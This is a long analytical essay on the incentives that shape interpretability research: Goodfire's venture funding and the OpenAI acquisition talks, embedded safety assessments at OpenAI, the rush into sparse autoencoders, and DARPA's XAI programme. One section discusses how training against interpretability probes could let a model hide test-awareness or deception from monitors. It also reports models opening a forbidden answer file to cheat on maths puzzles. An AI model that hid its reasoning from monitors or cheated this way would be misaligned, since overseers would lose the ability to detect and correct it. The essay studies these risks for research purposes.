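Frontier labs alone are unlikely to provide $1.25 billion a year in revenue. Five labs would each have to pay $250 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 researchers at $250,000 each. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, so a lab could build a very large team of its own for less. Goodfire would probably need many customers outside the labs, or a much bigger product than diagnostic tools. It has begun looking for a few partners that want custom models designed to be interpretable.

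Investors can also make money if somebody buys the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that an OpenAI executive suggested a price above $5 billion.

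At $5 billion, a 12% stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what the investors had paid months earlier. The companies did not reach a deal. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. After considering such an offer, they and their investors may find a modest, steady business disappointing.

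### How these expectations reach researchers

A company that must grow this quickly needs products, customers and results it can show to the next investor. Goodfire describes all three in its announcements, which name the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. McGrath likes intentional design partly because it lets researchers measure progress in interpretability by whether training produces the desired model. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument for proxy tasks, and McGrath likewise says that useful progress doesn't require a complete understanding of the model.

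Some customers need a correct explanation of a model as well as a tool that works. Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up, has a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which earlier research hadn't linked to diagnosis. A customer like this is paying to learn something true about biology, so a wrong explanation is useless even if the model predicts well. But the customer only needs an explanation of the part of the network that contains the discovery.

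Venture money can still pay for ambitious work on a scale that grants rarely match. Goodfire has promised to keep funding foundational research. If it spent a fifth of its third funding round, or $30 million, on that research, it could employ 24 researchers for five years. By comparison, the 2026 dataset of AI safety grants labels only about $1 million as interpretability funding.

One piece of foundational research has already attracted a potential buyer. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that single neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his reinterpretation of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects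 pointy objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

He then examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. If he is right, one of the main reasons for building SAEs was partly a mistake.

With a sample of 500, the sampling error is about four percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning, since a broad enough label could cover almost anything. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but overhyped, and points out that the old and new percentages measure different things. Nanda objects that a neuron with a clear meaning might still play a hidden part in a harmful plan by acting together with other neurons.

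The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks. This suggests that a start-up can profit from ambitious work before any customer pays for it, because a larger company may want the discovery or the people who made it. But investors who hope for such a sale have the most reason to fund research that looks like a breakthrough. Years of careful checking would be harder to sell, and Gao thinks such work already gets too little credit.

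Goodfire also has a commercial reason to share its findings. It publishes its research freely and rents out its tools, and Ho expects more interpretability research to bring the platform more users. This partly answers the worry that companies gain too little from basic research to fund it, though the extra users might choose competitors' tools if those were equally good.

### Training on the signal or saving it for the test

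Goodfire's intentional design conflicts with advice from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire. Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam, and he warns that training production models on its outputs "destroys the independence of their signal".

The toy probe, which gave the exam prompt's activation of (7, 1) a score of 25, shows how this could happen. Training that penalises high scores can move the activation to (4, −3), which scores zero. A real network could still encode that the prompt is a test in its many other neurons, where the probe would not detect it.

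McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method fail like this. To prevent it, the probe in Goodfire's work on hallucinations reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes text written by the model in training. The model in training can't lower its score by rearranging its own activations, so it has to change what it writes. Goodfire says the method held up through billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

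A frozen copy is a limited safeguard because it can't reveal a thought that the trained model never puts into text, and the model might still learn to write falsehoods that the copy treats as true.

McGrath also suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Training needs methods that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a final test could use AI agents that investigate the model at length. Whether this works depends on how different the methods are. If two tools each miss 10% of deceptive models, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same models. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and that his solutions are still hypothetical.

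Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment that Goodfire published on 5 November 2026. Models received maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open the file almost every time. When researchers used a probe to penalise cheating, the rate fell to near zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where these models looked at the answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for models without the penalty.

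These rates count what the models did, so they don't depend on the probe's accuracy. They are good evidence that training on internal signals can change behaviour, at least in models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. They are much weaker evidence that developers could still detect misbehaviour afterwards. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, says that when training changes a pattern so that the probe no longer detects it, recalibrating the probe can often fix this. Recalibration is easy when researchers can see which models opened a file. But if a model had found a form of deception nobody had noticed, researchers would have no examples to recalibrate with.

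An experiment could test whether training on interpretability signals makes a model's remaining flaws harder to find. Researchers would plant the same flaws in many models, try to remove them with and without the signals, and ask outside teams to use different tools to look for any that remained. If the teams missed more of the remaining flaws in models trained on the signals, Amodei's warning would be right for those tools. Goodfire hopes to sell this kind of training, so the result would be more convincing if somebody else ran the experiment.

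### Who can report bad news

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company. They include Goodfire, Apollo Research and the non-profit Transluce, which allows a comparison of organisations that have different products and publishing terms but work for the same client.

| Organisation | Own product | Task at OpenAI | What the public should get |
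|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Model design environment | Monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour | Some findings, over time |
| Apollo Research | Watcher | Investigate whether models undermine their developers' control | Two reports |
| Transluce | Docent, for analysing AI agents' behaviour | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Independent findings |

Apollo Research has published the clearest terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and it considers the right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.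 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises that the six-week pilot will provide independent insights to both OpenAI and the public. Goodfire will also publish, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four firms' assessments.

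Goodfire is therefore acting more like a supplier than an auditor. If its platform missed a serious problem, publishing the failure could put off other customers and lower its valuation in the next funding round. OpenAI might not want the problem known either. These incentives don't show that Goodfire hides failures, and McGrath's essay lists many unsolved problems. But a start-up can admit that its science is incomplete much more easily than that its product failed a client.

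Non-profits don't face pressure from shareholders, but they still depend on the lab. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting to "deepen these relationships over time", which gives all four organisations a reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back.

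Written publication rights probably do more to get unfavorable results published than a company's legal form does. A venture-funded company could agree with its client, before starting work, to publish how many known flaws its tools found and how many they missed. Investors might welcome this if the tools were good, because customers would have a reason to believe the company's claims.

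## Publication pressure and the rush into sparse autoencoders

Apollo Research had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to publish unwelcome findings. University researchers can usually publish whatever they find, but an unwelcome finding may do little for their careers. Students need papers to finish a doctorate or get a job, and reviewers at the main machine-learning conferences expect a paper to offer something new. This gives researchers a reason to invent new methods rather than check old ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good case for judging how much this matters, because many researchers worked on them before anyone tested them thoroughly on practical tasks.

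### What a paper needs

A student with three months for a project might find that an SAE detects harmful requests with 92% accuracy, which could be enough for a paper. If the student spends another month building a simpler detector that also reaches 92%, the paper loses its main claim.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods for detecting properties of text. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The apparent advantage kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline, the simple method that a new one has to beat. They were discouraged because they wanted SAEs to win, but decided that a rigorous negative result was still a contribution.

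*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came out of Neel Nanda's group at the training programme MATS, and ICML, one of the main conferences, published it. Short projects and peer review therefore don't always prevent negative results from being published. But the paper also remarks that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about SAEs on practical tasks in early 2025.

Some of the missing results may have been in blog posts. In April 2024, Google DeepMind posted research notes that included replications and negative results that did not yet meet its "bar for a paper". That same year, members of the team published a paper at NeurIPS, another main conference. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented a new SAE design as an improvement on the existing ones. When the team's own practical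 test of SAEs went badly in 2025, it wrote another post. The team itself, rather than a reviewer, judged these results a poor fit for a paper, but somebody who reads only conference papers would still miss them.

Competition to be first also discourages researchers from checking earlier results. Google DeepMind advises researchers to look for new model behaviour that nobody has properly investigated, because the easiest discoveries are still available there. It warns that once a finding becomes famous, many people will have the same idea for a follow-up. This is good advice for one researcher, but if everyone followed it, few people would check whether the first results were right.

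Gao describes a similar problem in ambitious work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he complains about the lack of credit for rigour. Suppose one paper explains a behaviour with a circuit that passes a lenient test, and another researcher spends a year finding a circuit that passes a strict one. The second paper explains the same behaviour, so it looks no more impressive than the first, and it looks worse if the strict test gives a lower score. Gao says nobody wants to write such papers. This is his personal opinion and he offers no data, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

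### How SAEs became popular

Anthropic published its first dictionary of features in October 2023, a month after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported a similar success. The earlier project had modest support: a place at MATS, grants to individuals from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and donated computing. Readers could see that a small group without a frontier model could do this kind of work.

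By April 2024, Google DeepMind's two main goals were to make SAEs work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. Researchers also kept redesigning SAEs, introducing the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants in 2024 and 2025. These differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries.

The number of publications grew too. The search behind the 2026 dataset of AI safety events found about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2024, though it covered all of mechanistic interpretability, not just sparse autoencoders.

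Most of the new designs competed on reconstruction error (how far the SAE's version of an activation is from the original) and sparsity (how few dictionary entries it needs). The toy layer with two neurons shows how these scores can mislead. Its exam prompt had the activation (7, 1), the sum of "test" (3, 4) and "arithmetic" (4, −3), and its shopping prompt had (4, −3). The correct dictionary reproduces both activations exactly, using an average of 1.5 entries per prompt. A dictionary with the entries (7, 1) and (4, −3) also reproduces both exactly but uses only one entry per prompt, so it scores better even though it has no entry for "test".

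Google DeepMind came to distrust such scores and says its own SAE research would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks.

### Tests on practical tasks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, looked for a task on which SAEs should have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, which can use everything in the activations.

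They trained on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also disguised some harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

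The ordinary probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

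The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. An SAE feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so the team cleaned the data before training either kind of detector. Without the SAE, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but not decisive alone. They changed direction because other groups had found similar problems, and they speculated that the field had put too much into SAEs.

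One of those groups, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models and tried to make the model mention each concept while answering unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

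| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (guessing is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
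| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

SAEs steered better than linear probes but far worse than prompting. Using labelled examples to choose each feature greatly improved their detection score, but only to just above the score for counting words. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to the feature descriptions, which came from an automated system that often lists particular words when the feature may represent something more abstract.

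### SAEs with random parts

A different kind of test checks whether an SAE's good scores show that it has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have no learned concepts to find. They then used a common scoring method, in which one language model writes an explanation of a feature and uses it to pick out the text that activates that feature.

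In many of the settings Heap and colleagues tested, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest, which had 6.9 billion weights. The researchers also found a difference that the score didn't measure. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Later-layer features in random models still responded to only one or a few words. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score whether or not the model has learned anything about bridges.

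In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the SAE. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many the SAEs recovered. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation in the data, which might seem like decent reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

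They then turned to real models and fixed either the dictionary entries or their activation rules at random values, or let the entries move only a limited distance from a random start. Two of their tests came from SAEBench, a set of standard tests that other researchers had released to judge SAEs on more than reconstruction.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
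| Whether a language model can explain the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features (SAEBench) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of meaningful features, not that trained SAEs learn nothing. In every version, part of the SAE still trained normally, and the entries that could move were able to turn by up to about 37 degrees. Many of the papers that reported an improved SAE had relied on such scores, so their results are weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

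### What SAEs are good for

SAEs have worked best when researchers didn't know what to look for. Two researchers supervised by Google DeepMind, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were studying why models hallucinate when they found SAE features that seemed to activate only for people and things the model could recall facts about. Changing these features could make a model invent facts about an unfamiliar person, or answer a simple question with "I don't know." A probe could have detected whether a model could recall such facts, but only after somebody had thought to test for it.

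SAEs have also been useful for examining data, as in Smith and colleagues' question-mark discovery. Smith and colleagues also credit Kantamneni's team with finding a single SAE feature that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels in a well-known dataset, because many of those labels were wrong. The same team found that simpler methods could reveal such problems too, so SAEs are convenient for this work but may not be necessary.

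Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was too harsh. They replaced the automated labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. If a feature was often active in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches that also affected the model's output and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several topics, these features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench.

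Jørgensen and Hansen's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better. Prompting also did better than in the original study, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Their SAE method needs labelled data, so it loses some of the appeal of a tool that finds features without labels. They call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and see its value mainly in research. Their result still matters because it shows that AxBench's low scores came partly from bad labels, not only from bad features, which the field wouldn't have learned if it had abandoned SAEs in 2025.

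### How a few results can move a whole field

*Herding* means following others' choice of topic more than one's own evidence supports. It can be sensible, as in an *information cascade*, where people can see what others chose but not why, and follow those choices instead of their own evidence.

Suppose a new method is equally likely to be worth pursuing or not. Each team runs a small trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The teams then decide in turn whether to pursue the method, and each can see what earlier teams decided but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a team follows its own trial.

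If the first two teams both choose the method, the third will too, even if its own trial is discouraging, because two favourable trials against one unfavourable trial still make it 70% likely that the method is good. The fourth team knows that the third would have joined whatever its trial had shown, so it learns nothing from that choice and reasons in the same way. Later teams can do the same, so a hundred teams could end up using the method on the evidence of two trials.

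If the method is actually bad, the chance that the first two trials both mislead is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and in the other 42% of cases they disagree and the process starts again. The whole field adopts the bad method with probability 9 ÷ (9 + 49), or about 16%. If 25 teams had shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

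If 30 teams try a useless method and one in ten succeeds by luck, readers may see three successful papers and never hear about the 27 failures. Publishing the failures would prevent this, but publication pressure discourages it.

### Whether researchers followed the herd

The rush into SAEs doesn't fit the cascade model perfectly, because researchers shared a lot of their evidence, including code and trained SAEs. There are also three ordinary reasons so many people could have chosen the same tool.

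The first reason researchers took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that the method looked promising, since it produced recognisable features and kept working on larger models. Trying it in 2023 was a reasonable bet, even if the results later disappointed.

Shared tools made it easier for researchers to keep working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia published labels for many of the features. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma because trained SAEs were already available for it, which saved them money. Smith's and Jørgensen's teams also used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in it could have affected all three sets of results.

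SAE research is also cheap to start. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which would cost $24 if renting the processor costs $2 an hour. A student can afford to train dozens of SAEs but probably can't afford to train a new kind of language model. The student might therefore choose SAEs even without knowing that anyone else was working on them.

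These reasons probably explain most of the initial rush. They explain 2024 less well, because researchers were still refining designs to improve scores whose practical meaning nobody had established. Sharing evidence does little to prevent a cascade if the evidence is uninformative. Smith and colleagues also write that they and much of the field had invested heavily in SAEs while it was unclear how well SAEs worked. Some herding therefore seems likely, though we can't tell how much from the record. A better test than counting papers would be to ask researchers what they had expected from SAEs before they started, and whether they would have chosen them if nobody else had.

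A cascade could also lead researchers away from SAEs. Google DeepMind could read the evidence behind other teams' negative results, but a student who drops SAEs only because a famous team did is acting on much less evidence.

### The divide with academia

Mechanistic interpretability has never depended entirely on peer review, and many of its best-known results appeared on company websites or forums. In their essay *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how the mechanistic interpretability community formed alongside a group of academics who were already studying the internals of language models. The word "mechanistic" sometimes describes a kind of explanation and sometimes a group of people, and they trace this confusion to the divide between the two communities.

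In his 2025 essay, Amodei complained of academic resistance to the field and was concerned by reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability. A single rejection is weak evidence of resistance, since conferences can't accept every proposal. That year ICML also published Kantamneni's paper and hosted a workshop on "actionable interpretability", which called for findings that people could use. ICML's organisers were evidently open to interpretability research, at least when it was practical or critical.

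Academic scepticism has been useful to the field. Wu's team worked mainly at Stanford, Heap's at the University of Bristol and Jørgensen's at the Technical University of Denmark. They compared SAEs with old, unfashionable methods and with each other's results, work that publication pressure is thought to prevent.

But these researchers usually offered more than a test. AxBench also introduced a steering method, ReFT-r1. Korznikov and colleagues presented their random SAEs as a reusable protocol, and Jørgensen and Hansen introduced a new way to label features. Adding something new may make a critical paper easier to publish, but it may also just reflect a wish to be constructive, and all three additions were useful.

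### Which kind of work the pressure favours

Publication pressure favours work that is new and quick to demonstrate, in both ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. An ambitious researcher can publish an SAE design that lowers reconstruction error, and a pragmatic one can be the first to apply a probe to a behaviour that appeared last month. The same pressure discourages slower work, such as finding a circuit that passes the strictest test or comparing the new probe with every reasonable alternative.

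Publication pressure probably does more damage to ambitious work. Checking a probe against good baselines might take a student a few extra weeks, and that check can become a paper in its own right. Explaining a whole network could take years, and the partial results may not look impressive. A researcher who needs to publish every year has to break that goal into pieces, and the pieces that are easiest to publish may not be the ones that lead towards full understanding. Much of the SAE boom looks like ambitious work divided into papers that each improved a score.

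The kind of work this pressure favours also depends on what reviewers currently admire. In 2024, a better reconstruction score could get a paper into a leading conference. If reviewers now insist on practical results, the same pressure will push students towards pragmatic work, including students who would be better at something else.

Conferences could reduce the pressure by accepting some studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results, as some psychology and medical journals already do. A student could then compare an SAE with the strongest available baseline, or apply one of Gao's stricter tests, without the paper's acceptance depending on the result. This kind of review would suit planned tests better than open-ended exploration, so it would help less with projects that have no obvious end date.

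## What government and philanthropic grants ask for

Government agencies and foundations choose among plans, while conferences mostly judge finished work. A call for proposals usually states a goal, the results the funder wants, how long the money will last, how the funder will judge success and who can apply. Each of these terms can favour one kind of interpretability research. For example, a team that needs ten years to explain a network can't easily bid for a two-year grant, and a funder who tests results on ordinary users will attract people who design for them.

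The best-documented example is the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA conceived it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit.

### What DARPA asked for in 2016

In August 2016, DARPA published a funding call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user is someone who relies on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for investigation. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that made the analyst trust every recommendation would do harm whenever the algorithm was wrong.

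DARPA chose the programme's name with these users in mind. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explanation. They point out that early AI systems could list every step of their reasoning, but this didn't give users what they needed. They don't consider a summary of a system's inner workings a sufficient explanation, whereas an accurate account of those workings is the whole aim of ambitious interpretability research.

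The call set two challenge problems, both based on military needs:

- **Data analysis.** A system sorts through video, images and other data and recommends items of interest. An analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms.
- **Autonomy.** A simulated vehicle, such as a drone, learns to carry out missions. An operator studies its explanations afterwards and decides which future missions to give it.

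DARPA suggested three ways to produce the explanations. *Deep explanation* meant changing neural networks so they learned more explainable features. *Interpretable models* meant using other kinds of machine learning whose structure people could follow. *Model induction* meant treating a system as a black box and building a simpler model that roughly imitated it. DARPA's example of this approach was LIME, the method that scores each input by its influence on a decision.

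Deep explanation left some room for research on a network's internals. DARPA proposed adjusting the training data, layers and training procedure to get more explainable representations, and OpenAI's sparse circuits later took a similar idea much further. But the call also invited model induction researchers to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. A plausible story might help an operator predict what a drone will do next, but ambitious researchers couldn't accept it as success if it described nothing that happens inside the drone's software.

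### What DARPA paid

The programme's official budget figures for 2018 to 2020 come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), and the 2017 figure comes from the previous year's edition. The table also includes Assured Autonomy, a programme that DARPA described as an outgrowth of XAI.

| Fiscal year | XAI | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | None |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $15.7 million |
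| 2019 | $18.8 million | $17.5 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million | $25.6 million |
| **Total** | **$73.4 million** | **$58.8 million** |

The XAI total leaves out 2021, and the 2020 figure is DARPA's request, which may differ from what it spent. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $73.4 million would fund about 73 researchers for four years. The program probably funded fewer, since the money also had to cover software and tests with thousands of participants.

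DARPA's Assured Autonomy program funded research on ways to guarantee that a learning system stays within safety limits, using formal proofs, simulation and monitoring. With this program, DARPA extended its work on trustworthy AI by paying for assurance about what systems do rather than for a fuller account of how they compute.

The budget books list XAI under applied research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, includes the Defense Department's definitions. Basic research seeks greater knowledge "without specific applications in mind", while applied research looks for the means to meet a recognised and specific need. XAI's managers would have found it hard to justify spending an applied research budget on open-ended study of neural networks.

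DARPA also stated that it would award no grants, and instead offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and a flexible arrangement called an "other transaction". A grant generally supports a researcher's own project, whereas the government uses a contract to buy something. XAI's teams had to send DARPA monthly reports on their progress and spending, present their work at six programme reviews, and deliver working software with its source code. The final product was a library of software modules that other people could use to build explainable systems, according to DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

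### The psychology of explanation

DARPA paid a separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study what makes an explanation good. The team had 6 months to draft a summary of psychological theories of explanation, 12 months to finish it and 24 months to build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work.

The Florida team described a chain of measurable effects. A user receives a decision and an explanation. Researchers can check the explanation against a list of criteria and ask whether the user is satisfied with it. The explanation then changes the user's *mental model*, their idea of how the system works, whose accuracy researchers can test. A better mental model should help the user do the task and lead them to trust the system when it deserves trust.

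In one of the programme's experiments, researchers tested the mental models that 124 people formed of an AI playing a simple strategy game. Some participants got no explanation, some saw which parts of the screen the AI was attending to, some saw the future rewards it predicted, and some saw both. The participants then had to predict the AI's next actions and write a "rulebook" describing how they thought it made decisions.

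The Florida team's chain has no step that checks the explanation against the network's computation. A user who can predict an AI's behaviour has a mental model that works, at least in the situations they have seen. But two explanations that helped users predict behaviour equally well would score the same, even if only one described the real mechanism.

### Tests with users

The Naval Research Laboratory served as the programme's independent evaluator. Each team chose its own test problem in the 18-month first phase, and the laboratory planned to set common problems for the 30-month second phase. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that explains nothing. The last condition shows whether a team has given up accuracy to make its system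 easier to explain.

By the end, the teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, a presentation he gave as programme manager in July 2021, says that about 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. His main conclusions were:

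- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that don't.
- Explanations improve people's performance only if the task is hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- An explanation that takes too much mental effort can make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice increases their trust much more than explanations alone.

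An explanation helps an analyst most when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An analyst who accepts them all gets 90 right. If explanations help the analyst catch 6 of the 10 errors but also lead them to reject 2 good recommendations, they get 94 right. If the AI made only one error in 100, even perfect explanations could add just one correct decision, and the analyst would have to read all 100 to gain it.

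A funder can learn a lot from these conclusions about what users need. The first is the weakest guide to quality, because people may like an explanation that misleads them. The second and fourth are more useful because they identify conditions in which explaining a decision achieves nothing or does harm. None of them covers whether the explanations accurately described how the systems worked, which the programme was not designed to measure.

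The contractor team of Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that researchers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation in which people will use them. This limits what one general toolkit can do, because a radiologist and a drone operator would need different versions.

XAI also produced results that had little to do with satisfying users. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and to correct its answer if it wasn't. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which somebody has secretly trained to fail on a particular trigger. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the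 automated detectors of the time did alone. The researchers also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit the same flaw, because an attack doesn't need the exact trigger.

The Carnegie Mellon project closely resembles what AI safety researchers now call pragmatic work, because it had a clear task, a planted flaw and a comparison with other methods. So a programme meant for end users could still produce tools for engineers.

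### Why DARPA got so little reverse-engineering

If a team had applied to DARPA in 2016 for funding to work out every step of a small image-recognition network, DARPA would have expected a demonstration after 6 months, another after 12 and a formal evaluation between months 14 and 16. The evaluator would have asked whether the team's explanations helped an analyst. A complete circuit diagram would probably have scored worse than a highlighted picture with a one-sentence caption, because the diagram takes more mental effort to read.

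The team would also have needed different people. Gunning expected 8 to 12 development teams, each with a budget of $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA eventually chose 11. He wanted every team to combine a machine learning group with a human-computer interaction group. Two researchers who both wanted to study the internals of networks would therefore have had to find a third, with expertise in users, to design the interface.

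Some teams did look inside networks. Charles River Analytics, which employed some of the people who wrote up the contractor lessons, searched a network for concepts that people recognise, then added or removed each concept and recorded the effect. Interpretability researchers use much the same logic today to test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. But the company turned its findings into stories that explained to users the main influences on a decision, because DARPA had asked for this.

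Druce and colleagues also wrote that no one can directly understand how a reasonably complex agent turns its observations into actions. People who believed this had no reason to attempt full reverse-engineering, even if the call allowed it. It is hard to tell whether the contractors held this view before they applied or came to it while working towards DARPA's goals.

DARPA could not have funded many people to reverse-engineer networks in 2016, because hardly anybody was doing it. OpenAI researchers published their first major series on circuits in 2020, when XAI was three years old and had already chosen its teams. The call therefore didn't turn an existing field away from ambitious work. Its larger effect was probably on people who might have started such a field sooner, and on the many researchers who learned to think of explanation as something to test on users.

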